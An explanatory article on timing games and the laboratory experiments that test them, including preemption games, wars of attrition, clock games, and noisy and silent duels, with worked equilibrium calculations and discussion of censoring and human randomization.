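# Laboratory experiments on preemption games, clock games and duels

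## What timing games are and how they are tested

In a timing game, each player chooses only when to take one known action. Suppose two firms are developing the same product. Launching today would earn $10 million, and each further month of work adds $5 million, up to $70 million after a year. The first firm to launch takes the whole market and the other gets nothing. If both launch in the same month, they split the money.

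If both firms wait out the year, they share the $70 million. But if one firm expects the other to wait, it can launch in month 11 and keep $65 million for itself. The other firm, expecting that, would rather launch in month 10. The same reasoning applies in every earlier month, because launching alone a month sooner always pays more than sharing. Both firms therefore launch today and collect $5 million each, a seventh of what they would have earned by waiting. Game theorists call this outcome an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. They call the month-by-month shift to earlier launches unravelling.

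The launch contest is a preemption game, a timing game in which the prize grows as everyone waits but the first to move gains most. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) describes the opposite case, the war of attrition, in which players take losses while they wait and the last to give up gains most. If the same two firms share a market too small for both, each loses $1 million a month until one leaves, and the other then collects $12 million. No single leaving date suits both firms. If both planned to leave in month 4, each would want to stay slightly longer and take the market.

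A mixed strategy, which picks the action or the moment at random with set probabilities, does work for both firms. Suppose each firm has about a one-in-twelve chance of leaving in any given month. Staying one more month then costs its rival $1 million and brings a one-in-twelve chance of $12 million, so the rival has no reason to prefer one leaving date to another. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) works out the equilibria of such games in general, including lopsided ones in which one player gives up at once because the other would hold on.

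Whether a product launch is a preemption game depends on the payoffs, which an experimenter can set. Sun (2025), in *To Commit or Not to Commit in Product-Innovation Timing Games*, analysed two firms entering a market with a product whose quality rises over time. In one worked case, where both firms fix their entry dates in advance, the second to enter earns about six times as much as the first.

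### Seen moves and private knowledge

Suppose a firm plans to launch a product in month 8 and its rival launches in month 5. If the firm can see the rival's launch, it can rush its own product out, spend longer improving it or drop the project. Otherwise it keeps to its original plan. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson use the standard terms "noisy" for a timing game in which players can watch and respond to each other, and "silent" for one in which each must settle on a time at the outset. The terms fit duels, where the question is whether a player hears the other's shot. Even in a noisy game, there is a delay between seeing a rival move and being able to respond, called the reaction lag.

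In Sun's model, when only one firm can commit to a date, it earns more than its rival, so being able to respond is not always the better position.

Private information matters just as much, because the unravelling in the launch example depends on everyone knowing how good both products are. Hopenhayn and Squintani studied competitors whose research advances in random jumps that only the firm itself observes. Each firm files for a patent once its result passes a threshold, which falls over time because each firm grows more worried that the other is about to file. When progress is public, fear of being beaten makes one firm willing to stop at a weaker result, which makes the other willing to stop at a weaker one still. Secrecy weakens this effect because a firm that cannot tell whether its rival is about to file has less reason to file first. Under some regularity conditions, the expected wait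 is longer than with public information. Gorno and Iachan, in *Competitive Real Options Under Private Information*, study a similar problem for firms that must choose when to release a product without knowing exactly how far their rivals have progressed.

In some experiments each subject privately knows their own cost of acting, and in others each privately learns, at a different moment, that the time to act has come. A subject with a private cost tends to plan around a prize value at which to move, called the threshold, rather than a date. The markup is the amount by which the threshold exceeds the player's cost, so someone with a cost of 60 who moves when the prize reaches 67 has a markup of 7. If the prize tends to rise, a lower threshold usually means an earlier move.

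Strategic uncertainty is different from all of this. It means not knowing what the other players will do, and it remains even after an experimenter has removed every doubt about the rules. A manager in the launch example could work out that both firms should launch today and still wonder whether the other manager has reasoned the same way.

### The usual laboratory procedure

Psychologists and economists have paid people to play timing games since the 1970s, and the procedure is now fairly settled. *Clock Games* (Brunnermeier and Morgan, 2008) reports a good example, run at the University of California, Berkeley in 2003. Brunnermeier and Morgan recruited 192 undergraduates in sessions of twelve, and each student attended only one session. An experimenter read the instructions aloud, so everyone knew the rules and could see that the others knew them too. The students then played the same game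 45 times at terminals, without talking.

In each round the computer split the twelve at random into two markets of six. Every student held an asset whose price rose by 2% about every half-second, and had to choose when to sell. The first three to sell received the price on the screen. The other three received the asset's "true value", which had stopped growing at some earlier moment that the students learned of only after a delay. After each round the screen showed the true value, all the sale prices and the earnings. Students got a dollar for every 50 units of play money and earned $15.16 on average for a session of 50 to 80 minutes.

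Other experiments vary the details. Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010), in *War of Attrition*, paid subjects for one round, picked at random afterwards, so that any round might count. To make waiting risky without long rounds, they gave each second a 1% chance of being the round's last. Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008), in *Preemption Games*, had 72 students play ten rounds alone before 25 rounds in groups of three. The solo rounds provide a baseline, because haste in them cannot be a response to rivals.

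Subjects play repeated rounds so that they can learn, and researchers often exclude the early rounds from their analysis. Brunnermeier and Morgan analysed the last 25 of their 45 rounds, and Oprea and colleagues analysed the last 10 of 20. This makes sense for testing whether play settles near the equilibrium, but it is less helpful for understanding decisions that people face once.

Experimenters reshuffle the groups between rounds because playing the same opponents repeatedly can change the best strategy. If the two firms played the launch game 45 times against each other, each could wait the full year as long as the other did, and punish an early launch by launching early in the next round. Waiting might then be sensible, and the one-round equilibrium would be the wrong benchmark. Brunnermeier and Morgan reshuffled their students randomly and anonymously after every round to reduce this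 risk. They also checked for signs of collusion, such as very long delays or everyone selling at an agreed price, and found none.

Rematching only partly solves the problem. With twelve people in the room and six in a market, any two students would have met in about 20 of the 45 rounds (45 × 5/11), though neither could have known when. Behaviour can also spread through a room, as when one impatient student teaches the others to be impatient. A cautious analysis therefore treats each session as a single observation, which leaves Brunnermeier and Morgan with 16 observations from 192 students.

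The computer records who moved, when, at what price or prize value, and what each player privately knew at the time. Small design details can spoil this record. In pilot sessions, Brunnermeier and Morgan found that students were listening for mouse clicks to work out when others had sold, which turned a silent game into a noisy one. They had students sell by moving the pointer over a box instead. Some students then moved the pointer into the box by accident, often within seconds of the start. To avoid counting some of these accidental sales as impatience, the experimenters removed sales in the first ten periods (each a half-second price step) from the data of two of their three treatments.

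They also worried about reaction lag, since a student can hardly respond to a sale within a very short price step. In studies of college-age people, the average reaction time to a light is about 0.19 seconds, well under the half-second step.

### Moves that go unrecorded

Censoring is the loss of data that occurs when a game ends before a player has shown when they meant to move. Suppose six traders all learn at the same instant that it is time to sell, and intend to wait 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 periods. If the game ends at the third sale, the computer records delays of 5, 10 and 15 periods, an average of 10, although the average intended delay was 17.5. In a preemption game, the most patient players are the most likely to have their data censored, so the error always makes players look hastier than they were.

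The lost traders still provide some information, because each of them evidently meant to wait at least 15 periods. One way to use it is to calculate, at each sale, the fraction of those still waiting who sold. That fraction was one in six at period 5, one in five at period 10 and one in four at period 15, which leaves half the group still waiting. Statisticians call this the product-limit estimate, and Anderson and colleagues used it for their data. It assumes little about how intended waiting times are distributed, but it cannot estimate the distribution beyond period 15.

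Brunnermeier and Morgan estimated the delays they could not observe by assuming that delays in two of their treatments followed a bell curve around a common average. In their main treatment, the recorded delays averaged about 7 periods for the first seller, 10 for the second and 12 for the third, and the corrected estimate was about 17. The equilibrium delay was 23 periods, so the recorded averages were roughly half of the prediction or less, while the corrected estimate was about three-quarters of it. The estimate is rough, with a standard error above 5, and Brunnermeier and Morgan warn that the method is sensitive to assumptions about the errors.

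It is better to design the experiment so that less data is lost. Anderson and colleagues waited until the end of each round to tell subjects that a rival had seized the prize, so players who had already lost kept playing and showed when they would have moved. Some rounds still ended before everyone had moved, so for some tests they used only the quarter of the data in which the prize had risen highest, where 7 of 456 choices were missing.

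Wars of attrition have the same problem, since the contest ends when one player leaves and researchers don't see how long the winner would have stayed. Oprea and colleagues focused on the player with the higher cost in each pair, who in theory leaves first and in their data did so 76% of the time.

### Early by which standard?

A move is premature if it comes earlier than a stated benchmark. Experimenters use two benchmarks, the equilibrium and the best reply to how the other players actually behaved, which is the timing that would have earned the most against them.

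The equilibrium strategy can differ greatly from the best reply to a player's actual opponents. If a student's rivals in the launch game always launch in month 8, the student's best reply is to launch in month 7, which earns $45 million. The equilibrium strategy is to launch today, seven months earlier, which earns $10 million.

The best reply also depends on the whole range of opponents a student might face, not just the one they happened to draw. If half the rivals launch in month 4 and half in month 8, launching in month 3 earns $25 million for certain, while waiting until month 7 earns $45 million half the time, or $22.5 million on average. Month 3 is now the best reply, even though a student who waits until month 7 may get lucky and earn more.

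A choice that departs from the equilibrium can also be the best one against actual opponents. Anderson and colleagues calculated the equilibrium for players who add the same markup whatever their cost. The equilibrium markup was 7.15 points under one set of conditions and 7.81 under another. Against the subjects' actual choices, the best fixed markup was 7.5 in both. A subject with a markup of 7.5 was therefore a little early by the equilibrium in the second set but exactly right against actual opponents. Differences this small would have little effect on pay, but they show that the equilibrium is no guide to earnings by itself. In the same experiment, the full equilibrium strategy would have earned very slightly less against the subjects' actual choices than the average subject did.

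The equilibrium is the right benchmark for testing the theory, and the best reply is the right one for asking whether players could have earned more. Oprea and colleagues marked on their charts the exit times that would cost a player at most 5% or 10% compared with the best reply, which helps to distinguish expensive mistakes from harmless ones.

The calculated best reply is only as accurate as the record of what opponents meant to do. If censoring makes opponents in a preemption game look hastier than they were, the best reply will also be too early, and a subject who moved too early can appear to have timed the move well.

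## Duels in which both players hear the shot

The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Duel* defines a duel as a contest between two opponents with limited ammunition, in which each player's strategy is when to fire. In most versions the players walk towards each other. A player's accuracy function gives the probability of hitting the opponent at each moment, which rises as the duel goes on. Waiting therefore improves a player's shot but gives the other player a chance to fire first.

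In a noisy duel, each player learns at once that the other has fired.

### When to fire

Suppose Ann and Ben have one bullet each. If Ann fires and misses, Ben hears the shot and knows she has no bullets left. He can then walk up to her and fire when he cannot miss, so missing is as bad for Ann as being hit.

Ann's current chance of hitting is p and Ben's is q. If Ann fires now, she wins with probability p. If Ben fires now, Ann wins only if he misses, which has probability 1 − q. She would therefore rather shoot than be shot at when p is greater than 1 − q, that is, when p + q is greater than 1. Ben compares q with 1 − p and gets the same condition. Both players should therefore fire at the same moment, when p + q reaches 1, even if one is a better shot than the other.

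Neither player should fire before p + q, the sum of their chances of hitting, reaches 1. If Ann waits an instant, either Ben shoots, which gives her better odds than her own shot would have, or he doesn't, and her next shot is slightly more accurate. Once the sum passes 1, each player would rather shoot than be shot at, so anyone who plans to fire late should expect the rival to fire just before. The rival should expect the same, so both players move their planned shots earlier until p + q equals 1.

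If Ann and Ben both start at zero and gain 5 percentage points of accuracy every second, they should fire after ten seconds, when each has a 50% chance of hitting. If Ben gains only 3 points a second, they should fire after 12.5 seconds, when Ann's chance is 62.5% and Ben's is 37.5%, which again add up to 100%. Ann waits longer than she would against an equal opponent because Ben's shot is less dangerous. Ben should fire even though he will probably miss, because if he let Ann fire first, his chance of winning would be no better.

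In a duel where both players hear the shot, the pressure to fire earlier stops at the moment when the players' chances of hitting, p and q, add up to 1. IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, explains how that pressure arises. If the better shot planned to fire first, the weaker shot would want to fire before then, so the better shot would fire sooner still, and so on back to the start of the duel. The launch game in the previous section does unravel all the way to the start, because a firm that launches alone is sure to get the market. In a duel, a player who fires first and misses gives the win to the rival, and a shot at the very start would almost certainly miss.

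Ann doesn't need to predict what Ben will do. If she plans to fire at 12.5 seconds and Ben fires earlier, his chance of hitting is below 37.5%, so she wins more than 62.5% of the time. If he waits, she fires and wins 62.5% of the time. Ben's plan to fire at 12.5 seconds guarantees him at least 37.5% in the same way. The two guarantees add up to 100%, so neither player can count on more. (If both fire at the same instant, the result depends on how the game scores a tie. An experimenter can avoid ties by making the players take turns.)

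Extra bullets make both players fire sooner, because a miss is no longer always fatal. Suppose Ann and Ben are equally accurate again, but Ann has two bullets and Ben has one. If Ben fires and misses, Ann wins. If Ann fires and misses, each has one bullet left and the duel is even. When accuracy reaches one third, Ann wins two thirds of the time whether Ben fires (1 − 1/3) or she does (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2), so that is when to shoot. If Ann shoots then and misses, both should wait until accuracy reaches one half.

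Two equally accurate players with m and n bullets should fire when their accuracy reaches 1/(m + n), and the player with m bullets wins with probability m/(m + n). With two bullets each, they should fire when their accuracy reaches one quarter.

### The first duel experiments

In *Decisions of Timing in Bipolarized Conflict Situations with Complete Information* (1974), the psychologists James Kahan and Amnon Rapoport had ten pairs of men play a computer simulation of a noisy, Western-style duel. Each pair played 420 duels over three sessions. The two players always had the same accuracy function, but Kahan and Rapoport systematically varied the number of bullets each started with, so differences in aim could not explain differences in firing times between the conditions.

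Kahan and Rapoport (1975), in *Decisions of Timing in Conflict Situations of Unequal Power Between Opponents*, extended the work to players with unequal accuracy, a case game theorists had only recently solved. Ten pairs of men each played 256 duels over two sessions, and this time the experimenters varied both accuracy and the number of bullets. In both studies they compared the men's play with predictions from the mathematical theory of duels.

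The experimenters kept each pair together for hundreds of duels. Unlike the firms in the launch game, duellists have nothing to gain from tacitly agreeing to wait, because whatever improves one player's chance of winning reduces the other's by the same amount. But players can learn each other's habits over a long series, and the men in each pair influenced each other throughout. Each study therefore provides ten independent observations, however many duels the pairs played.

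### A duel in twenty steps

Ruffle and Volij's *First-Mover Advantage in Two-Sided Competitions* (2012) reports a larger experiment with 288 students at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. The duel had 20 steps, and each player had one bullet. Player 1 could fire on odd-numbered steps and Player 2 on even-numbered ones. Each student saw a table of every hit probability and typed in the step at which they planned to fire, without knowing the opponent's plan. The student who chose the earlier step fired, and lost the duel if the shot missed. This rule had the same effect as letting both players hear the shot, since a player who knows the opponent has missed can walk up and fire at point-blank range.

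When players take turns, a player should fire if their chance of hitting now plus their rival's chance of hitting on the next step is greater than 100%. In one of the experiment's games, Player 1 had a 58% chance on step 7 and Player 2 had a 35% chance on step 8. The sum was 93%, so Player 1 should wait. Player 1's chance on step 9 was 72%, so the sum for step 8 was 107% and Player 2 should fire. That shot misses about two times in three, but letting Player 1 fire on step 9 would leave Player 2 with only a 28% chance of winning.

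Students played four such games, with different probabilities:

| Game | Predicted shot | Chance of winning by firing | Chance of winning if the rival fires next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Player 2, step 8 | 35% | 28% |
| B | Player 1, step 13 | 75% | 73% |
| C | Player 1, step 7 | 68% | 61% |
| D | Player 2, step 12 | 28% | 26% |

Each pair played one game repeatedly until one player had won five duels. After a practice series, every student played eight of these best-of-nine series, each against a new opponent, playing each game in two series. Students earned 30 shekels for taking part plus 10 for each series they won, about $20 on average for a session of up to two and a quarter hours. Ruffle and Volij mainly wanted to know whether the method of deciding who is Player 1 affects who wins a series, but their data also show how well people time a shot.

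This duel is an unusually clean test of timing. Its solution involves no randomizing, and there are no hidden moves or private signals. Students' attitudes to risk shouldn't matter, since each choice changes only their chance of winning the same prize. Students typed in their plans, so slow reactions and slips of the mouse could not affect the timing. The computer recorded both players' plans in every duel, even when one never got to shoot, so the data were not censored.

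The equilibrium step was also a best reply to the students' actual choices in all four games, so a student who didn't know the opponent's habits could not have done better with another step.

### How close the students came

Students chose exactly the predicted step 56% of the time, compared with the 10% expected if they had chosen at random from their ten steps. They were within one turn of the prediction 88% of the time. The predicted shot ranged from step 7 to step 13, and the predicted step was the most common choice in every game, so students weren't relying on a simple habit such as firing halfway through.

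Although a student could have solved each game by adding neighbouring numbers in a table, 44% of choices missed the predicted step. Ruffle and Volij designed the games so that some mistakes would have little effect on the chance of winning. Against an opponent who played correctly, an error of one turn in the direction that changed who fired lowered a player's chance of winning by 7 percentage points in games A and C, but by only 2 points in B and D. Students chose the predicted step about 4 percentage points more often in A and C than in B and D.

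The published totals also allow a rough estimate of whether the player who was not supposed to shoot first tended to err early or late. Both players chose their predicted steps in 35% of duels, and the shot came on the predicted step in 41.3%. The difference, 6.3%, consists of duels in which the predicted first shooter fired on time and the opponent had planned to fire too late. If predicted first shooters chose the right step as often as students in general, in 56.1% of duels, then the opponent shot too early in 14.8% of duels (56.1% minus 41.3%). On that assumption, opponents planned to shoot too early more than twice as often as too late.

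The gap depends on this assumption and would disappear if the right player was on time in only about 48% of duels. But an excess of early shots would fit what experimenters have found in other timing games.

The results of the series can't show whether players fired too early. The student who started a series as Player 1 won between 54.5% and 58% of the time, depending on how the roles were assigned, close to the predicted 56.2%. But if the player who should have held fire had shot one turn early in every duel, Player 1's chance of winning would have fallen by 7 percentage points in game A and 2 in game D, and risen by 7 in game C and 2 in game B. These changes cancel out, so the overall results could match the theory even if players often fired too early.

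Students tended to plan a later shot if their opponent had planned a late one in the previous duel, and they delayed more if the opponent had been at least two turns late. This is sensible if the opponent is likely to be late again. In game A, a Player 2 who expects Player 1 to wait until step 13 can fire on step 12 with a 55% chance of hitting, instead of on step 8 with 35%. Players don't need to adjust in this way to an opponent who fires too early. If Player 1 fires on step 5 with a 42% chance of hitting, Player 2 wins 58% of the time with any later planned step, including the correct one.

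### Whether practice helped

Players improved slowly with practice. The share of choices that matched the prediction rose by about 1 percentage point with each duel in a series and by about 2 points with each new series. The gains between series add up to roughly 15 points from the first paid series to the eighth.

Students played better in duels that mattered more to the outcome of the series, such as a deciding ninth game, but this effect disappeared once Ruffle and Volij accounted for experience. These duels tend to come late, when students have had more practice.

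Students also did better when they stayed in the same role for longer. They chose the predicted step 49% of the time when the roles alternated after every duel and 52% when the loser became Player 1. They chose it 63% of the time when the winner became Player 1 and 61% when one student was Player 1 for the first five duels. These last two methods usually kept students in the same role from one duel to the next, the former because Player 1 had the advantage in every game. Students could then repeat or adjust their previous choice instead of working out a choice for the other role. Ruffle and Volij did not test this explanation, but it fits the order of the four results.

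Learning was hard partly because the outcome of a duel was a poor indicator of whether a student had chosen well. In game D, a Player 2 who always fired on the correct step would still lose 72% of duels against an opponent who also played correctly.

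## Silent duels and the difficulty of acting at random

In a silent duel, a player does not learn whether the other has already fired and missed. Suppose Ann and Ben walk towards each other again with one bullet each. Each player's chance of hitting equals the time on a clock that runs from 0 to 1, so a shot at time 0.3 hits 30% of the time. A player who hits the other gains a point, and the player who is hit loses one. If both miss, neither scores.

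In the noisy version, both players should fire at time 1/2. That rule depends on each player hearing the other miss. In a silent duel, Ben can fire and miss without Ann knowing, so she may waste her own bullet a moment later.

### Why a fixed moment fails

Suppose Ann always fires at time 1/2 and Ben knows it. He can fire just before her and hit half the time. When he misses, Ann fires and hits half the time. Ben wins 1/2 of the duels and loses 1/4, and both miss in the rest, so he gains an average of 1/4 point per duel. Ha (2019) uses this example in *Three Way Duels*, a mathematics thesis, to show that the noisy-duel rule cannot be the solution to the silent duel.

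Other fixed moments fail too. If Ann always fires at time x, Ben can fire just before her. He then wins with probability x and loses with probability (1 − x)x, for an average gain of x². Or he can wait until the end, when he cannot miss. He then wins if Ann misses and loses if she hits, for an average gain of 1 − 2x. Waiting is the better reply only when x is early.

Ann's best fixed moment to fire is about 0.414, where both replies earn Ben the same amount, but she still loses about 0.17 of a point per duel. There is also no equilibrium in which both players fire at fixed moments. Each could earn more than zero by replying well to the other's fixed moment, but they can't both do so at once because one player's gain is the other's loss.

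### The solution

Ann has to vary her timing so that Ben cannot profit from knowing her strategy. Mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied such games extensively between 1948 and 1952. Alpern and Howard (2017), in *A Short Solution to the Many-Player Silent Duel with Arbitrary Consolation Prize*, credit the published solution to Samuel Karlin's 1959 textbook. In that solution, a player never fires before time 1/3 and then fires at a random moment with density 1/(4t³).

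The density gives the chance of firing in any short interval. Ann should fire between 0.40 and 0.41 just under 4% of the time, and between 0.80 and 0.81 about 0.5% of the time.

Suppose Ann follows this strategy and Ben fires at some time t after 1/3. Ann has already hit him with probability (3 − 1/t)/4, so he is still standing with probability (1 + 1/t)/4. His shot then hits with probability t, so his chance of winning is (1 + t)/4. Ann wins if she hits him before t, or if she survives his shot and hits him afterwards. Those chances also add up to (1 + t)/4, so Ben's average score is zero whatever time after 1/3 he picks.

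| Ben fires at | Ben wins | Ann wins | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1/2 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 3/4 | 43.75% | 43.75% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Firing before time 1/3 loses on average. If Ben fires at time 0.2, for example, he hits 20% of the time. Ann's shots hit half the time overall, so she wins half of the remaining 80%, or 40% of all duels.

The formula follows from requiring that Ben's average score be zero if he fires at any moment Ann might use. Write H for the overall chance that Ann's shot would hit, and A(t) for the chance that she fires and hits before time t. Ben's average score from firing at t is t(1 − A) − A − (1 − t)(H − A), which simplifies to t(1 + H) − H − 2tA. Setting this to zero gives A(t) = (1 + H)/2 − H/(2t). Ann has certainly fired by time 1, so A(1) must equal H, which makes H equal to 1/2. A(t) is then zero at t = 1/3,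 so she can't start earlier. A shot at time t hits with probability t, so the derivative of A(t), which is 1/(4t²), equals t times the density of her firing time. The density is therefore 1/(4t³). Ha reaches the same result by solving a differential equation.

Ann's average firing time is 1/2, the same as in the noisy duel, but she fires before 1/2 with probability 5/8. Half her shots come before about 0.45, and only about 3% come after 0.9. If accuracy rises by 5 percentage points a second, she never fires in the first 6.7 seconds, usually fires within 10 seconds, and occasionally waits almost until the players meet.

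The solution depends on the players' accuracy, not on time. If both players' accuracy rises slowly and then quickly, the earliest they should fire is still when it reaches 1/3. Ha also solves the case where the players cannot fire until their accuracy is already above 1/3, perhaps because they have to reload. If their accuracy is 0.4 when they can first fire, each should fire at once with probability 5/8 and otherwise wait until it reaches at least 0.5. If it is already 0.5, both should fire immediately.

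Alpern and Howard solved the problem for any number of equally skilled players, each shooting at a separate target, where the hit from the greatest distance wins. They suggest interpreting the game as a research tournament, in which a long shot is an attempt at a hard problem and nobody knows what the others are attempting. If the players share the prize when everyone misses, nobody should fire before accuracy reaches 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of players, or 1/6 with five players.

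If two players get nothing when both miss, neither should fire before accuracy reaches about 41%, compared with 33% when they share the prize. Both would then miss about 17% of the time instead of 25%.

### Testing whether people can randomize

Rapoport (2017) lists four duel experiments among his publications. Two are the noisy-duel studies with Kahan. The other two, with Kahan and William Stein, are *Decisions of Timing in Conflict Situations of Incomplete Information* (1973) and *Decisions of Timing in Experimental Probabilistic Duels* (1976). Rapoport reprinted both in *Experimental Studies of Interactive Decisions* (1990). Kahan and Rapoport used "complete information" to mean noisy duels, so "incomplete information" in the 1973 title suggests silent ones.

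The best-known tests of randomizing use simpler games. A silent duel is hard to use as a test because a subject who faces an equilibrium player earns the same average score from every moment after 1/3, and so can't learn from the pay which times to use or how often. The experimenter would also need a long series of duels to tell random choices from habits. With only three or four actions, it is easier to compare how often people choose each one with how often they should.

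In *Nonmetric Test of the Minimax Theory of Two-Person Zerosum Games* (1987), Barry O'Neill had 25 pairs of students play a card game 105 times. Each player secretly chose a joker, an ace, a two or a three. The row player won if both chose the joker, or if neither did and their cards differed. Otherwise the column player won. In equilibrium, both play the joker 40% of the time and each other card 20% of the time, and the row player wins 40% of the rounds.

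The averages were close to this. Across both roles, students played the joker about 40% of the time, and row players won about 41% of the rounds. O'Neill took this as support for the theory.

The winning rate is a weak test, however. If both players had picked the four cards equally often, the row player would have won 43.75% of the rounds, close to 40%. If either player uses the equilibrium frequencies, the row player wins 40% of the time whatever the other does.

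James Brown and Robert Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, reanalysed O'Neill's data and reached a different conclusion. Row players had chosen the joker about 36% of the time and column players about 43%. These errors offset each other, leaving the combined average close to the equilibrium rate of 40%. With 2,625 choices in each role, random play at the equilibrium frequencies would rarely put either figure more than 2 points from 40%. Many individual students were also further from the equilibrium frequencies than chance would explain.

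The order of the choices was a bigger problem for the theory. If a student is choosing at random, the last few rounds don't help predict the next card. Brown and Rosenthal found that students' choices depended on what they and their opponents had played before. Students also switched cards too often. A player choosing at random with the equilibrium frequencies would repeat the previous card in 28% of rounds (16% for two jokers in a row and 12% for the same number card twice). People tend to think that runs of identical choices don't look random, so they avoid runs that a random process would produce.

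Switching too often could hurt a player in a silent duel, because varying the firing time helps only if the opponent can't predict it. Suppose Ann alternates between firing at 0.4 and at 0.6 to keep Ben guessing. If he spots the pattern, he can wait until the end when she is due to fire at 0.4, which earns him 0.2, and fire just before her when she is due at 0.6, which earns him 0.36. She then loses 0.28 per duel on average, more than the 0.25 she would lose by always firing at 1/2.

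Amnon Rapoport and Wilfred Amaldoss found a similar split between groups and individuals in a game based on patent races (*Mixed Strategies and Iterative Elimination of Strongly Dominated Strategies*, 2000). Two players secretly decide how much to invest. The one who invests more wins a prize, neither wins if they tie, and neither gets the investment back. Suppose the prize is 10, the stronger player has 5 units to invest and the weaker has 4. In equilibrium, the stronger player invests 5 units 60% of the time and 1 or 3 units 20% of the time each. The weaker player invests nothing 60% of the time and 2 or 4 units 20% of the time each.

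Rapoport and Amaldoss found that their subjects' combined choices supported the equilibrium, but individual subjects' choices did not. Subjects fell into several types according to how many steps ahead they seemed to reason.

A group can therefore appear to randomize when few of its members do. If 5/8 of the players in a room always fired before 1/2 and the rest always fired later, with the right spread of favourite times, the room's overall distribution of firing times would match the silent-duel solution exactly. A player who met a new, anonymous opponent in every round could not exploit this. But if Ann and Ben played each other a hundred times, each could learn the other's favourite time.

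*Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2010) reports a continuous-time experiment in which the way players were matched strongly affected play. In the game, each player does best to be aggressive when the other gives way and to give way when the other is aggressive. Players could change their choice at any time during a 120-second period and earned money continuously. When everyone came from a single population, play settled close to the mixed equilibrium. When the experimenters split the same players into two populations that played against each other, play moved towards an equilibrium in which one side was aggressive and the other gave way.

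### The reluctant duellist

The economist Daniel Ellsberg questioned whether a sensible player has any reason to randomize. His essay *Theory of the Reluctant Duelist* (1956), which *Decisions of Timing in Bipolarized Conflict Situations with Complete Information* cites, criticised the advice to players in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's founding book on game theory.

His objection applies to the silent duel because, whatever Ann believes about Ben, some fixed moment is at least as good for her as the random strategy. If she expects Ben to use the equilibrium strategy, she earns zero on average from any moment after 1/3, so she has no reason to randomize with the exact probabilities in the formula and could do just as well by always firing at 1/2. If she expects him to do something else, such as firing at 1/2, she can earn more by firing just before him than by randomizing.

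The usual reply is that randomizing protects Ann when she has no firm belief about Ben, or when she fears that he can predict her. The equilibrium strategy guarantees her an average payoff of zero even if Ben knows it in advance, and no fixed firing time can do that. Ellsberg thought this guarantee would mainly appeal to someone who worried most about the worst case. Such a person would be a reluctant duellist, preferring not to fight because an even duel offers nothing better than staying out of it.

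How good the reply is depends on whether Ben can find out what Ann will do. If they meet once and he knows nothing about her, his uncertainty already protects her, and she gains nothing by randomizing. If they meet often, or he has watched her fight others, the guarantee is worth up to a quarter of a point per duel to someone who would otherwise always fire at 1/2.

Later game theorists defended the mixed strategy differently, as a description of what Ben believes about Ann. She may have settled on a moment for reasons of her own. The equilibrium requires only that neither has a better choice, given their uncertainty about each other. This avoids Ellsberg's objection, but it doesn't explain why Ben's beliefs should match the formula 1/(4t³).

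*Man versus Nash* tested Ellsberg's point fairly directly by having people play against a program that always used its part of a mixed equilibrium. Each subject played either a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, or a game in which a player could guarantee the equilibrium's average pay by using a safe strategy instead of the equilibrium one. Since the program never reacted to what the subjects did, they had no need to be unpredictable.

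Only a minority of the subjects played in line with the equilibrium. In the zero-sum game, more of them chose their actions about equally often, and in the other game more played the safe strategy. We would expect this from Ellsberg's argument, because randomizing in exactly the right proportions brought no reward. The result doesn't show how the same people would play against an opponent who was trying to predict them. O'Neill's students faced such opponents and still switched too often.

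### Private information as a substitute

Players don't need to randomize if each privately knows something that affects the best moment to act. John Harsanyi made this argument in *Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (1973). He supposed that each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways the other player cannot see. Each player then has one best action, which may differ for a player with slightly different payoffs. An opponent who knows only the range of possible payoffs is as uncertain as if the player had randomized.

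In the war of attrition between two firms in a shrinking market, each firm has to choose its exit time at random when both firms' losses are public. If each firm's costs are private, a firm with high costs can leave early and a firm with low costs can hold out. Neither then chooses at random, but each still has to guess when the other will leave.

Oprea and colleagues tested a game of this kind, based on a model by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, in 3,800 laboratory wars of attrition. Subjects earned 100 points a second while they shared a market and 400 a second when they had it to themselves. In half the sessions, a subject who left the market earned a private amount per second, which the computer redrew every round. In the other half, subjects paid this amount per second while they stayed in the market.

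A subject whose private amount is 300 gives up 200 points a second by staying in the shared market. If the rival leaves, the subject gains 100 points a second for the rest of the round, which lasts another 100 seconds on average because each second has a 1% chance of being the last. The average gain is about 10,000 points, so staying another second is worthwhile only if the rival has at least a 2% chance of leaving in that second. A subject whose private amount is 200 gives up only 100 points a second and stands to gain about 20,000, so a 0.5% chance is enough.

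Subjects with higher costs should therefore leave earlier. When private costs ranged from 40 to 460, the model's predicted exit time is about 7.5 seconds for a subject with a cost of 300 and about 63 seconds for one with a cost of 200. When costs ranged from 95 to 405, the times are about 9 and 87 seconds. Subjects should leave sooner under the wider range because a rival is more likely to have a cost below 100 and so never leave.

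These equations are hard to solve, and Oprea and colleagues doubted that any subject was solving them, but the results were close to the predictions. The median difference between actual and predicted exit times was zero. As the model predicts, the higher-cost player usually left first. This happened in 76% of pairs, and in almost all pairs with a large difference in cost. The lower-cost player left first in 18% of pairs, and the round ended before anyone left in the other 6%. At most of the typical exit times, a player would have lost less than 5% of the best available earnings.

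Subjects also left sooner under the wider range, as predicted, and they behaved much the same whether they were losing money in the market or giving up money they could have earned outside it. But because of censoring, Oprea and colleagues could estimate exit times only for roughly the upper two-thirds of the cost range. A median can also match the prediction exactly while many individuals leave too early and others too late.

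Still, this is a better match than people achieved in the card game, probably because subjects could base their decisions largely on their private costs. A subject with a high cost had a clear reason to leave early and didn't have to find a pattern that an opponent couldn't predict. Even a rough rule, such as leaving quickly when the cost is high, would make the right player leave first in most pairs.

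Oprea and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier three-player war of attrition by Marc Bilodeau and colleagues, in which everyone knew everyone's payoffs. In theory, one particular player should have volunteered, but that player did so only 41% of the time, compared with 33% if all three had been equally likely to volunteer. The experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but full information didn't make the game easier to play.

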